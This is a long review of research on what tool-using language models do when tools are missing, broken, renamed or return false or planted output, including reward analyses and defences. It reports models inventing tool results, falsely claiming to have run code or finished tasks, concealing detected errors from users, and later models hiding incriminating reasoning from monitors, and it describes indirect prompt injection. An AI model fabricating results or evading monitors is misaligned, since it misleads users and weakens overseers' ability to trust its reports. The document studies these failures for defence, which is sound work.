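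Yin and colleagues checked whether ReCall had simply made the model worse at following instructions. The model's scores on two instruction-following tests fell by only 2.6 and 1.4 points, while its score on a separate tool-calling test rose from 13.6 to 23.5. A developer who looked only at those results would have concluded that the model had improved.

It is less clear what changed inside the model. The researchers used a similarity measure that runs from 0 to 1 to compare its internal activity before and after training. After training on GSM8K, similarity stayed above 0.9 for mathematics questions but fell below 0.75 for tool questions in the early and middle layers. This suggests that mathematics training disturbed how the model processes requests for tools. But the model trained on SynTool failed 90.2% of the no-tool questions, and its activity shifted by about the same amount for tool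 tasks and mathematics. A shift specific to tools therefore can't be the general explanation for these failures.

### Two attempted repairs

The simplest fix was a prompt instruction not to use any tools that were not explicitly provided. This was the closest the study came to telling a model that it had no tool. It lowered the no-tool failure rate only from 90.2% to 87.5%, so the model's strong habit of calling tools mostly persisted.

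The second repair, direct preference optimisation, trains a model to favour one response in a pair over the other. When the tool was missing, the preferred response stated that it was missing and the rejected one contained a made-up result. To stop the model from refusing everything, the training also included pairs where the tool was available, in which the preferred response used it correctly and the rejected one refused to help.

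Preference training cut the failure rates to 55.8% and 71.4%, still well above those of the starting checkpoint. It also lowered the SynTool reward from 0.45 to 0.34, so the model lost about half of what it had gained from tool training. Yin and colleagues call this a fundamental trade-off between reliability and capability. That is a strong conclusion to draw from two fixes to one 7-billion-parameter model, both applied after the habit had formed.

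### When a call fails or the tools change

Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?*, studied models that learned to use one set of tools and then had to work with a different set. Their model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had 12 tools for looking up places in Beijing, such as one that returns coordinates for a name and another that returns a phone number for coordinates. Some questions needed six calls in a row. They replaced the names and phone numbers with random strings so that the model couldn't answer from memory and had to either find another way to answer or tell the user it couldn't.

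The researchers trained one version by fine-tuning on worked examples and another by reinforcement learning, then tested both on 880 questions about places neither version had seen. The table gives accuracy in percent. Where only one tool was changed, the score is an average over three tools, each changed in turn.

| Condition | Starting checkpoint | Fine-tuned | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
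| Same tools as in training | 29.3 | 82.3 | 91.4 |
| A spare tool added, everything working | 24.4 | 81.8 | 89.2 |
| One tool returns an error, spare available | 22.2 | 55.3 | 67.7 |
| One tool returns nothing, spare available | 19.8 | 55.2 | 62.5 |
| The error message names the replacement | 23.1 | 57.3 | 89.1 |
| One tool's name becomes a random code | 22.4 | 65.2 | 86.0 |
| A tool keeps its name but does something else | 20.8 | 49.8 | 68.7 |
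| Lookups must happen in the reverse order | 20.2 | 39.7 | 43.6 |

Many questions never need the altered tool, so the models failed far more often on the affected questions than the overall drops suggest.

When the error message named a replacement tool, the model trained by reinforcement learning switched to it, and its accuracy did not change. When the message said only "This tool is unavailable now", the same model's accuracy fell by about 21 points, even though its prompt listed the spare tool. Accuracy fell further when the tool returned an empty result, because nothing in the result indicated that the tool was broken.

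The fine-tuned model often continued as if the call had worked. In one test, the distance calculator returned an error saying it now required "mode=3" instead of "mode=2". The model trained by reinforcement learning repeated the call with the new setting. The fine-tuned model made up an explanation, writing that mode 3 meant one place was a sub-point of the other, and then looked up an unrelated phone number. All its training examples showed calls that worked, so it had never needed to respond to an error.

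Lv and colleagues also scored how quickly each model switched away from a broken tool. If $n$ is the number of failed attempts with the old tool, the score is $e^{-(n-1)}$, which gives 1 for switching after the first failure and 0.37 after the second. Averaged over the three tools, the starting checkpoint scored 0.57 when a tool returned an error. The fine-tuned model scored 0.08. The model trained by reinforcement learning reached 0.49 early in training and finished at 0.37. Both trained models were slower to switch than the starting checkpoint, but they still answered more questions correctly in every condition because they were much better at the task.

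Neither kind of training prepared the models for a change in the order of the steps. In training, for example, the models used a phone number to find a name, then the name to find coordinates. When the tools required the reverse order, both models often tried the old one, even though the descriptions in the prompt gave the new order.

The study covers one small model in one artificial setting, and a larger model might adapt better. *The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents* (2026) addresses the same problem and describes ToolQA-D, a test in which the names, inputs and behaviour of tools change over time without the agent's knowledge.

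### Refusing when nothing will work

In another test, a necessary tool returned a fatal error and there was no replacement, so the only good response was to decline. The starting checkpoint declined 12.2% of the time. Fine-tuning on tool use raised the model's accuracy by more than 50 points but cut that rate to 0.2%.

Of the two trained models, the fine-tuned one tended to answer without mentioning the error, while the one trained by reinforcement learning often wrote that the tool seemed to be unavailable and then made up an answer.

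The reward explains why. Suppose a correct answer earns $R$, an honest admission earns $h$, and a made-up answer has a probability $g$ of passing the check. On average, making something up earns more than admitting failure when

$$gR > h$$

If a model earns no reward for admitting that it can't do a task, even a tiny chance of passing gives an attempt the higher expected reward. Lv and colleagues gave a reward of 0.8 for a correct answer plus up to 0.2 for the right format, so a wrong answer could still earn something. Every training problem also had a solution, so declining was never the right choice.

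Raising $h$ encourages honesty, but it can also teach a model to give up on hard problems it could have solved. A developer can limit this by rewarding admissions only on tasks known to be impossible, though the model then has to learn to recognise those tasks.

Lv and colleagues tried something similar with examples instead of rewards. In 30% of the fine-tuning data, they introduced problems such as renamed tools, errors with instructions for recovery, and fatal errors followed by a refusal. The refusal rate rose from 0.2% to 99.6%. The failure signals in Crespin and colleagues' training data were a milder version of this idea.

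Training on one kind of error did not teach a model to handle the other, so a developer who wants a model to both recover and refuse has to train for both. A model trained only on recoverable errors learned to recover but refused just 1.7% of the impossible tasks. One trained only on fatal errors refused 99.2% of them but remained poor at recovering.

The combined training also greatly reduced the accuracy lost when tools changed, so the model hadn't simply learned to refuse everything. The sizes of these gains are uncertain, because the summary figures don't all match the detailed ones. On the reversed lookups, the ordinary fine-tuned model's drop is 28.0 in the summary but 43 points, or 52% in relative terms, in the detailed scores. The refusal rate is probably inflated, because the training and the test used the same kind of fatal error in the same setting. Even so, the results are a good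 reason to doubt that honesty about missing tools must reduce ability as much as it did in *The Reasoning Trap*.

### Fabricated results in commercial models

OpenAI released o3 in April 2025. The system card for o3 and o4-mini describes models that use tools, including web search and Python, as part of their reasoning. That year, Transluce, an AI research lab, reported that a pre-release version of o3 wrote that it had run code when it had no tool for doing so. The fine-tuned Qwen3 model behaved similarly when it wrote imaginary programs because it no longer had its interpreter.

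OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) says that o3 sometimes made false claims about its actions or reported finishing tasks that it hadn't. OpenAI suggests that training may reward models for tricking unreliable graders, which corresponds to a high value of $g$ in the inequality above.

OpenAI trained the reasoning version of GPT-5 on tasks that were partly or entirely impossible and rewarded it for admitting this. In some tasks, the developers disabled the browsing tool or made it return error codes. In others, they removed an image the user's question was about, or gave the model a coding job that needed network access it didn't have. They then measured how often each model's responses misrepresented what it had done or thought, which they call deception.

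| Test | o3 | GPT-5 (reasoning version) |
|---|---|---|
| Browsing with broken tools | 61% | 11% |
| Question about a missing image | 87% | 9% |
| Coding task with an obstacle | 47% | 17% |

GPT-5 did better than o3 with broken browsing tools mainly because it was better at reporting that it couldn't find something, not because it knew more. Without web access, GPT-5 answered 40% of the short factual questions in SimpleQA wrongly and o3 46%, a much smaller difference than with broken tools.

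But OpenAI had trained GPT-5 on the same kinds of failure that it tested, so the results may not carry over to failures the developers didn't think of. On AbstentionBench, an outside test of whether a model holds back when a question has no good answer, GPT-5 held back in 53% of the cases where it should have, up from 44% for o3. AbstentionBench measures something different from OpenAI's tests, but the smaller gain suggests the training helped less with unfamiliar problems.

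OpenAI also looked for deception in a large set of conversations representative of everyday use. An automated monitor read the models' reasoning and flagged about 4.8% of o3's responses and 2.1% of GPT-5's. These figures cover all deception, including minor kinds such as leaving out citations, so they don't show how often a model fabricated a tool result. In a check on OpenAI's own dataset, 81% of the monitor's flags were correct and it caught 84% of the deceptive cases. If deception is rarer in real conversations than in that dataset, a larger share of the flags would be false alarms.

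Reading a model's reasoning to detect deception may be getting less reliable. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to reveal incriminating information in its reasoning and better at controlling what it writes there. If a model fabricates a result without any sign of it in the reasoning, a monitor that reads the reasoning is less likely to notice. Comparing the model's claims with its tool-call log doesn't have this weakness, because the log shows whether a call took place.

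The same card describes a simulation of more than 54,000 tasks from OpenAI's internal use of Codex, its coding agent. Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol. This result is encouraging, but the flags cover far more than false claims about tools, so it can't be compared with GPT-5's 11% on broken browsing. In September 2026, OpenAI added a caution that observing no failures in its alignment tests does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

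### When a provider withdraws a service

Sometimes a tool is withdrawn permanently. Microsoft shut down its Bing Search APIs, which let other companies' software send queries to its search engine, on 11 August 2025, and directed customers to a replacement in its Azure cloud service. Establishing how this affected answers would require records from the products that relied on Bing, with the same questions asked before and after the change.

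The experiments suggest that the effect of losing a search tool would depend on what each developer did next. If a developer removed the tool and its description from the prompt, the answers would be only as good as the model's unaided recall. If the developer left the old description in place, every search would return an error, and the model might invent results. A developer who connected a new search engine would face the problem that Lv and colleagues studied. In their experiments, even renaming a tool lowered the fine-tuned model's score by about 17 points and the score of the model trained by reinforcement learning by about 5.

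Before a provider withdraws a tool, a developer can test all of this by switching the search tool off, making it return errors, and renaming it, then comparing the model's answers with the log of calls. The test should include questions that the model can't answer from its weights, because a correct answer from memory can hide a false claim to have searched.

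## What models do when a tool returns wrong or planted output

Researchers call it a silent tool error when a tool runs normally but returns a wrong answer. A missing tool usually leaves a trace, such as an error message or a gap in the prompt, but a silent error leaves none. The software adds the wrong answer to the context under the same label as a correct one, so the model can judge it only by its content.

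Suppose a calculator returns 97,160 for 347 × 28. A model can copy that number without doing any arithmetic, but to notice the mistake it must still be able to do some without the calculator. Rounding gives 350 × 30, or 10,500, so 97,160 is far too big. If the calculator returned 9,816 instead, checking the size or the last digit wouldn't reveal the error, and the model would have to do most of the multiplication itself. Wrong facts are even harder to check. If a search engine returns the wrong year for a footballer's transfer, the model can't estimate the right one, so it has to remember the year or find another source.

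### Useless results

Kumar and colleagues tested how bad search results affect CARL, a model they trained with separate credit for each step. They took 200 questions that the starting model had answered correctly at least once in five unaided attempts, forced CARL to search for each one, and replaced the results. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| What the search returned | 7 billion weights | 3 billion weights |
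|---|---|---|
| Useful passages | 85.5 | 77.5 |
| Nothing | 83.0 | 74.0 |
| A passage about a different question | 79.5 | 71.5 |
| Garbled text | 78.0 | 69.5 |

The most harmful tool result lowered the larger model's score by only 7.5 points, or 15 questions. Its score when the tool returned nothing is the best guide here to what it can do alone. Garbled text lowered the score to 5 points below that, so even text that made no claims did a little harm. The smaller model's losses were about the same size.

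Kumar and colleagues conclude that the model's performance drops only mildly when a tool malfunctions, but none of the outputs they substituted was both plausible and false. The model can fall back on its own answer when a result is empty or garbled, whereas a well-written passage containing the wrong answer would compete with it. The researchers also didn't run this test on models trained with other methods, so it doesn't show that CARL caused the small drops.

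### A broken calculator

Sun, Min and colleagues (2024) ran an early test of plausible false output in *Tools Fail*. They gave 300 arithmetic problems, such as 9 × (20 + 7), to five models of the time, including GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5, along with the output of a calculator that was always wrong. They made the correct answers wrong by changing a digit, adding or removing digits, or flipping the sign. Accuracy fell by up to 47% below the models' best unaided results. The models tended to copy the wrong number and invent a justification for it.

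A sentence in the prompt warning that the tool could be wrong helped the weaker models most. When the models wrote out their reasoning, the warning raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 46% to 81% and Gemini 1.5's from 93% to 95%.

The researchers then gave the models the simpler job of accepting or rejecting an output. Half the outputs were wrong, so guessing would score 50%. With no warning and no written reasoning, GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 scored 92% and the smaller Command-R scored 62%. Models rejected wrong outputs more often on sums they could solve alone. But the larger models also caught most of the errors in sums they couldn't solve, perhaps because a rough check is easier than an exact calculation. Their detection rate dropped sharply for answers above a million.

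### False results from search, assistants and code

In 2026 Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, tested 14 models that called the tools themselves. There were three tools:

- **Web search.** The models answered 418 factual questions. An editing model rewrote the search results to support a false but plausible answer, such as a former German chancellor in place of the current one.
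- **A sub-agent.** This is a second language model that reads documents and reports back. The researchers replaced one main claim in each of its summaries with a false one.
- **A code executor.** The models solved 300 calculations, each with a single operation. The researchers multiplied or divided every number the program printed by a factor between 1.01 and 2, and reversed the sign in half of the problems.

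The adoption rate is how often a model's final answer used the false content it received. The override rate is the same measure for questions the model had answered correctly in at least two of three attempts without a tool. The table gives averages over the 14 models, in percent.

| Tool | Accuracy without the tool | Adoption rate | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 54.7 | 68.0 | 56.4 |
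| Sub-agent | 28.8 | 40.1 | 26.8 |
| Code executor | 85.3 | 35.5 | 33.5 |

On 90 of the search questions, the researchers also tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and xAI's Grok 4.6. These stronger models adopted the false answer 49 to 59% of the time and gave up 33 to 40% of the answers they had got right on their own. The samples are small. Opus gave up 40% of its correct answers, but the true rate could plausibly be from 26 to 54%.

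It was partly reasonable for the models to believe the altered search results. The editing model changed every claim that bore on the question, so further searches returned the same false answer. Someone who remembered one chancellor and then read several pages naming another would probably believe the pages. This reasoning doesn't apply to facts that can't change. Without a tool, all 14 models correctly answered that Laika was the first animal to orbit the Earth, yet several switched to Albert II after reading the altered results.

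The code results are harder to excuse because the errors were large, as in the calculator example, where the answer is ten times too big. Yang and colleagues introduced errors of between 2 and 101 times, and the models adopted 24.5% of them on average. GPT-5.4-nano adopted 54.7%. However, the prompt told the models to use the executor, and some may have taken this as an instruction to report whatever it printed.

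Unlike the models in the search test, the agents in *When Tools Silently Lie* (Tao and Yin, 2026) had access to correct data. They analysed small tables, and a program altered what their tools returned without changing the tables themselves. For example, an agent asked which store had the highest revenue might receive the right amount attached to the wrong store, an error it could correct by reading the original rows. On 118 tasks with a GPT model, the success rate fell by 26 to 39 percentage points, depending on the agent software. The program altered nothing in 14 to 26% of the runs, so the fall was probably larger among agents that did receive false data.

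### Noticing an error and rejecting it

A model can notice a wrong result and still report it. Yang and colleagues read the reasoning of models that had adopted false numbers from the code executor. When the thinking version of Qwen3-30B did this, it noted a conflict or problem in 88% of cases and wrote down the correct value in 73%, but none of its final answers warned the user. Across all the models, only 4.2% of the answers that adopted false search or code results included a warning, and most of those came from one model, Meta's Muse Glimmer.

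The models' internal activity also differed after right and wrong outputs, and in three models a simple classifier trained on that activity could tell the two apart almost perfectly. The researchers tried to use this signal by pushing the activity in the direction associated with wrong outputs. A small push made Qwen3-30B adopt fewer errors and answer more accurately. The other two models also adopted fewer errors, but their accuracy didn't improve in the same way, so they were often replacing one wrong answer with another.

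Longer tasks make it harder to measure whether an agent notices an error, because it may ignore the error, report it, or work around it without comment. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) ran six models on 24 tasks, such as booking travel and managing files, and introduced a single fault partway through. Some faults produced an error message. In others, which were silent, the tool returned a changed number, a list with an item missing, or a replaced field. The agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of attempts with an error message and 58.8% of attempts with a silent fault. They also did so in 26.8% of attempts where the tool had worked, so silent faults raised the rate by about 32 percentage points.

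Silent errors had little effect on the final state of the files and bookings. But an agent can read a wrong value and report it to the user without changing any files.

Kraishan compared three models that reason at length with versions from the same families that don't. The reasoning models noticed faults 9.3 points less often but changed their next action 10.4 points more often, and the final outcomes did not clearly differ. This seems to conflict with Yang and colleagues' finding that the thinking versions of two Qwen models adopted plausible false results less often. Kraishan's measure of noticing may explain part of the conflict. Another language model judged whether an agent had noticed a fault from what the agent wrote next, so an agent that noticed a fault but didn't mention it counted as having missed it.

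### Planted content

Some false output is deliberate. Anyone who can publish a web page or edit a shared document can plant text that a search tool may find. The text might contain false claims that the model repeats, or instructions that it follows instead of the user's. Planting such instructions is called indirect prompt injection. Tao and Yin exclude it from their tests, which change the evidence an agent receives but never its task.

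Yang and colleagues' altered search results amount to an extreme case of planting, in which false claims have replaced every honest source. An attacker would usually control only some of the results, and a model that compared them could notice the disagreement. The rates above are therefore a better guide to what happens when planting fully succeeds than to the risk of an ordinary search. Tao and Yin tested a milder version, planting a few rows or snippets that looked relevant but supported a wrong conclusion. The agents still got 69% of those tasks right, averaged over nine combinations of model and agent software. In 22% of the runs where they received the planted evidence, they adopted it without checking or commenting on it.

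The apparent source of a false result made little difference to whether models adopted it. Yang and colleagues labelled false results as coming from Wikipedia, Reuters, Reddit or X and told six models to take the labels into account. On average, the models adopted 72.4% of the false results labelled Wikipedia and 71.1% of those labelled X. Labelling the results as having low reliability reduced adoption to 70.3%, from 75.4% with no label.

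### When the tool is right and the model is wrong

Ignoring tools would be a poor defence, because they are usually right. Suppose a tool is right with probability $t$ on some question and the model with probability $m$, and that their mistakes are independent. If they disagree and one of them is right, the chance that it is the tool is

$$P = \frac{t(1-m)}{t(1-m) + m(1-t)}$$

Suppose a tool and a model make independent errors, and they disagree on a question that one of them has right. If the tool is right 99% of the time and the model 90%, the tool's answer is correct in about 92% of such cases. If the tool is right only 80% of the time, this falls to 31%. The model should use the answer from whichever is more reliable on that question, so it needs a good estimate of both. In an experiment where every tool result is false, the tool is far less reliable than any the model is likely to have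 met in training, and the model's habit of trusting tools would work well elsewhere.

*MemToC* (2026) tests whether models can tell when to trust a tool's answer over their own. For 542 factual questions, it records each model's answer without a tool, then supplies tool results known to be right or wrong. When a model's own answer was right and the tool's was wrong, four models kept their answer only 6.5 to 17.1% of the time. They followed a correct tool 86.0 to 93.1% of the time, and repeated the tool's answer 78.4 to 86.0% of the time when both were wrong. The models seem to follow the tool at nearly the same rate whether it is right or wrong.

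Models also make the opposite mistake, rejecting correct information, though less often. In Crespin and colleagues' test of changed facts, Qwen3 was more likely to ignore a correction in its prompt when the subject was well known. *Investigating Tool-Memory Conflicts in Tool-Augmented LLMs* (2026) gives the more serious example of a model whose medical knowledge contradicts current practice or a patient's latest data. The firmly stored facts that help a model resist false passages also make it more likely to reject true corrections.

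### Does unaided ability protect a model?

If checking an answer requires the ability to produce it, models with stronger unaided abilities should adopt false output less often. Some evidence supports this. In Yang and colleagues' tests, models adopted false results for 13% of additions and 57% of logarithms. They adopted false search results for 60% of facts that never change and 77% of facts that change quickly. When given false summaries of papers, they adopted the false claim for 24% of papers old enough to have been in their training data and 55% of newer ones.

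When models could answer a question alone, they still adopted a false answer from search 56.4% of the time on average. The overall adoption rate suggests that they did so roughly 80% of the time on questions they couldn't answer alone. Some of that difference may arise because the facts models know are also the famous, stable ones.

Models seem to accept false output more often when it takes more work to check. Even when a model could work out a logarithm alone, it accepted a false one 58% of the time, compared with 13% for additions. Adding two numbers takes one line, while a logarithm to three decimal places takes a lot of working. The sign of a result is even quicker to check, and the models adopted 56% of the false numbers that kept the right sign but only 15% of those with the sign reversed.

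Comparisons between models are less favourable to the idea. The table shows four of the 14 models in the code test.

| Model | Accuracy without the tool | Override rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | 93.6 | 60.2 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 93.0 | 4.7 |
| Qwen3-30B, not thinking | 65.6 | 52.2 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 77.0 | 14.9 |

Muse Glimmer and GPT-5.4-nano are equally good at arithmetic, but one gave up its right answers almost 13 times as often as the other. Across all 14 models, the correlation between unaided accuracy and override rate was about −0.1 for the code executor and −0.6 for search. Models with better recall therefore tended to resist false search results more, though 14 models from a handful of families are a small sample. Better arithmetic gave almost no protection against false output from the code executor, and how each company trained its models to treat tools probably mattered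 more.

Yang and colleagues gave six models the same kind of false calculations either as output from the code executor or as part of the user's prompt. The models adopted 40.2% of the false results from the code executor and 1.8% of those from the user. Each model had the same weights in both setups, so the models could reject such errors but often didn't when the errors came from their own tool. The setups also differed in whether the models could call a tool at all, so the source of the numbers alone may not explain the whole gap.

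Weak unaided ability can still make misplaced trust in a tool worse. *AgentAbstain* (2026) describes a task in which models were poor at spatial reasoning and also accepted a tool's verdict as proof that their answer was correct. This is a single case, but it shows how the two problems can combine. Unaided ability seems useful for catching errors but not sufficient.

None of these experiments varied a model's unaided ability while keeping everything else the same. A researcher could do this by giving the same false interpreter output to the two versions of Qwen3-4B-Thinking that Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned, one with written solutions and one without. This would show whether the gap between their unaided scores affects how many errors they catch.

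### Instructions to check

The simplest defence is an instruction in the prompt. Yang and colleagues tested three such instructions on six models. The table shows accuracy when the tool results were correct and adoption when they were plausible but false, both in percent.

| Instruction | Search: accuracy | Search: adoption | Code: accuracy | Code: adoption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.2 | 75.4 | 99.8 | 40.2 |
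| Compare results with what you know | 90.9 | 67.6 | 100.0 | 31.2 |
| Verify conflicting results with more tool calls | 94.2 | 70.0 | 99.9 | 30.4 |
| Report conflicts to the user | 93.3 | 72.0 | 99.9 | 38.6 |

Telling models to compare results with their own knowledge reduced adoption of false results most for search, but it also made them doubt correct results. Telling them to verify conflicts barely reduced accuracy. The models still adopted about 30% of the false calculations and 70% of the false search results.

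Kraishan found that a similar instruction did not help. When told to check briefly whether each result was what they expected, two Claude Haiku models noticed 59.6% of silent errors, compared with 60.6% without the instruction. A warning had helped a great deal in the 2024 calculator test by Sun and colleagues. Kraishan suggests that a general instruction becomes less effective partway through a long task, whereas Sun and colleagues asked about one output at a time.

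### Second attempts and second sources

Tao and Yin compared several ways of giving an agent another chance, using Claude Haiku 4.5 on the same 118 tasks. Only the first eligible tool result was false. A single attempt succeeded 89% of the time. Starting again from scratch and taking the second answer succeeded every time, but took about twice as long. Giving the second attempt the first answer and telling it to check succeeded 90% of the time, and a version with a detailed checklist succeeded 97% of the time. The plain retry did best, perhaps because the first answer can influence the model checking it.

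The retry worked because the tool was returning correct data again. In a separate experiment on 24 tasks from public data, the researchers controlled what data the agents received on the second attempt. With correct data, the agents recovered in 48 of 48 retries and in 47 of 48 reviews of the earlier work. When every relevant value was still false, they never recovered. In another experiment, where later results could also be false, agents checked and still gave the false answer in 101 of 1,572 runs. In 78 of those runs, every relevant check had also returned false data.

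A second source is useful only if it can give a different answer from the first. Running the same query twice on the same broken database adds confidence without adding evidence. If no independent source exists, switching the tool off may be better than continuing to use it. *Don't Blindly Trust It* (2026) found that the same agents could do worse when they kept receiving misleading results than when they received none.

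### Training on faulty tools

Training models to resist false results has helped less than we might expect. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B on examples that included resisting false search results. The rate at which the model adopted false results then rose from 68.8% to 78.6%, and its accuracy with correct results fell from 94.5% to 85.6%. Direct preference optimisation, which favoured answers that resisted the false result, lowered adoption in all three models tested, but by at most 4.7 points. That largest reduction came with a 1.7-point drop in accuracy with correct results.

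Lv and colleagues had far more success when they trained a model to decline after a fatal error. An error message is easy to recognise, so the model only had to learn how to respond. To resist false search results, a model has to judge each one, and a few thousand examples may not teach that. *MemToC* also reports that fine-tuning improved models' choices between their own answers and the tool's, but 19 of the 20 combinations of method and model made them less likely to decline to answer after a tool error or when a question was unanswerable.

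### Checks outside the model

Other defences prompt the model to check the tool's output. Sethi (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, studied tools that reported success but returned values that were redacted, cut short or otherwise unusable. Requiring the model to write whether the retrieval had succeeded before it answered reduced dishonest answers from 14.1% to 0.9%. This works for visibly unusable values, but it may do little about a number like 97,160, which looks like a normal result.

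Software can also check results before they reach the model, for example by testing whether a price is positive or a required field is present. *Outcome Monitors* (2026) describes such a system and tests it on faults based on real incidents. The system caught 25 of 30 faults that broke a rule about structured values but only 6 of 27 that were hidden in plausible text, since a wrong name in a well-formed sentence breaks no rule. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026), an audit of a collection of scientific tools, points out that incomplete results cause a similar problem because later steps can still build on them.

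The monitor flagged 0.8% of 53,078 recorded responses from 427 public tools. That isn't a reliable estimate of how often tools fail, since some flags may be false alarms and the monitor misses most errors in text. The monitor also didn't raise the share of tasks that agents completed. In the episodes where the researchers could track a false value, it spread to later steps about one time in five, and about two thirds of those episodes still passed the task-completion test.

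## How much unaided competence is worth keeping

A developer could protect users against missing and faulty tools by training a model to do more on its own. This takes training time, and memorizing facts also takes capacity in the weights, which leaves less of both for other things. Some prominent people in the industry would rather build small models that reason well and look up facts.

### The case for small models with tools

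Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has described his ideal as "a very tiny model that has superhuman reasoning capabilities", with room for a trillion tokens of context and access to every tool imaginable. He added that OpenAI wasn't about to release such a thing, according to Windows Central's *In Sam Altman's world, the perfect AI would be "a very tiny model ..."*

Andrej Karpathy, who worked at OpenAI in its early years, calls a similar idea the cognitive core. The forum post *Andrej Karpathy on LLM cognitive deficits* quotes his definition, a model with a few billion weights that "maximally sacrifices encyclopedic knowledge for capability". In a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, he argued that pretraining both fills a model with facts and builds its ability to solve problems. He would keep that ability and remove most of the facts, which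 he suspects do harm. People are bad at memorising, so they have to look for general patterns, while a language model can recite a random string after seeing it once or twice. He would like models to remember less "so that they have to look things up".

Karpathy offered this as an intuition. The tiny models that Houliston and colleagues trained give it some support, because they learned general lookups only once there was too much to memorise.

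Altman and Karpathy both want to remove knowledge and keep reasoning, so neither is defending the kind of damage that left a fine-tuned Qwen3 model writing programs nobody ran. Their argument extends easily to arithmetic and to searching through cases, though, and in its general form it has four premises:

1. Tools do the task better than the model does.
2. Tools are nearly always available.
3. Room in the weights and time in training have better uses.
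4. A developer who turns out to need the ability can train it back.

### Doing a task and checking it

Tools are better for long exact calculations. Opus 4.8 never solved the deepest version of the hidden-function task alone, but almost always solved it with code. Karpathy compares the facts a model absorbed in training to a hazy memory of something read a year ago, and text in its context to working memory. A model answers questions about a book much better with the relevant chapter in its context.

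The objection is that the model must still judge what the tool returns. Huang and colleagues ask how a model can know when to trust a tool, and observe that the less time it has to answer, the more it must accept without checking.

Checking usually takes less ability than doing. If a model multiplies 347 × 28, which is 9,716, rounding is enough to catch a wrong answer of 97,160, but not one of 9,816. Casting out nines catches 9,816 without repeating the multiplication. The model adds up the digits of each number, repeating until one digit is left. This gives 5 for 347 and 1 for 28, so the digits of the product should reduce to 5 × 1 = 5. Those of 9,716 do, but those of 9,816 reduce to 6. Casting out nines misses 97,160, which has the same digits as the correct answer plus a zero, and it would miss about one random error in nine, so a model needs both checks.

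A developer could therefore let a model lose long multiplication but keep the checks, provided that the model uses them. In Yang and colleagues' tests, strong arithmetic alone did not ensure this. There is no similarly easy way to check isolated facts.

### When many models depend on one provider

A service that works 99.9% of the time is down for almost nine hours a year. Suppose 1,000 products each rely on a separate search service that is this reliable. On average, one of them is without search at any moment, and its users can switch to another product. If all 1,000 rely on the same service, they all lose search during the same nine hours. Users then have no working product to switch to, and anyone who does the work by hand gets all the requests at once.

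Contracts with two search companies help less than they seem to if both companies depend on the same cloud host. If each is down for a share $q$ of the time and $\rho$ is the correlation between their outages, then

$$P(\text{both down}) = q^2 + \rho\,q(1-q)$$

If $q = 0.001$ and outages are independent, both are down at the same time for about half a minute a year. A correlation of 0.1 between the outages raises that to about 53 minutes.

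Tool use can also lead models to share wrong answers. If a popular database contains a false figure, every model that relies on it will repeat the figure, and a user who compares several of these models will find that they agree. A model that answers from its weights might give the right figure instead, unless its training data contained the same mistake.

Unaided ability protects best against the failure of tools that the model's developer doesn't run. It doesn't help when an outage also takes down the model, which is likely if the developer runs the model and its tools on the same servers.

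### What the freed room is worth

Leaving facts out of a model frees a lot of its capacity, while leaving out arithmetic mostly saves training time. Google's FACTS tests also suggest that small models lose little accuracy if they can search.

Larger models seem to have advantages beyond knowing more facts, though. Sean Goedecke observes in *Can small AI models think as well as large ones?* that bigger models are generally better, solving problems more elegantly and staying coherent for longer while calling tools. If coherence depends on size, a very small model might use even perfect tools poorly.

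Karpathy himself wrote, in a 2024 post that Simon Willison quotes, that the facts are hard to remove because demonstrations of thinking are "entangled" with knowledge in the training text. He argued that models would have to get larger before they could get smaller, because developers need a large model's help to rewrite that text. He told Patel that most documents in a pretraining set are rubbish, and that big models use most of their capacity to memorize them. A capable model could filter the text down to the parts that teach thinking, and a small model could then learn from a larger one.

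Patel thought the core might be even smaller than the billion weights Karpathy had in mind. He pointed out that OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b is far better than the original GPT-4, which by his account had over a trillion weights. Developers are clearly getting more ability from each weight, but the comparison doesn't show how much of the reduction in size came from leaving out facts.

Even Karpathy would keep a basic curriculum in the core and drop the esoteric facts, because if a model looks up everything, he said, "you can't think in your head". Crespin and colleagues found that their models wrote worse queries when they knew less about the subject, which supports his view. Karpathy also expects his ideal model to recognise when it doesn't know something. Current models seem poor at this, judging by the needless tool calls that Zeng and colleagues counted.

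### Training an ability back

Huang and colleagues argue that forgetting can be desirable when information goes out of date. A figure for the population of the United States lasts about a decade, a president's name about four years, and an interest rate much less. Without replay, their models that learned to write tool calls forgot earlier tasks more than models that answered directly, but they learned new tasks better, which the researchers suggest may be a good trade-off.

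The argument applies better to interest rates, which change, than to arithmetic, where 347 × 28 is always 9,716. Huang and colleagues were also writing about tasks their models had learned in sequence, including the use of particular tools, and not about giving up unaided skills. If anything, their results add a complication, since a developer who retrains a model to work alone may have to retrain its tool use as well.

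How long retraining takes depends on what survived of the ability. Results of the relearning experiments ranged from near-complete recovery after brief retraining to savings of less than a fifth. In any case, the developer needs suitable training data and tests to show that the ability has returned and that nothing else got worse. Retraining makes sense after a provider has permanently withdrawn a tool, but an outage of a few hours will probably end before retraining finishes.

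Developers could also keep the old weights and have software send questions to the older model during an outage. Storage costs almost nothing, since a model with 30 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 60 gigabytes. The older model would lack whatever the newer one had learned since, and the developer would need spare computers to run it and regular tests of the switch. Still, this may be cheaper than making one model good at everything.

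### A break-even rule

Keeping an ability costs something on every use and pays off only when a tool fails. Let $q$ be the share of uses in which the tool is missing or wrong, $d$ the damage that the ability avoids in each of those uses, and $c$ the cost of keeping the ability, spread over all uses. (The earlier formula for lookup models used $q$ for the share of lookups that worked, so the letter has the opposite meaning here.) The ability is worth keeping if

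$$q \times d > c$$

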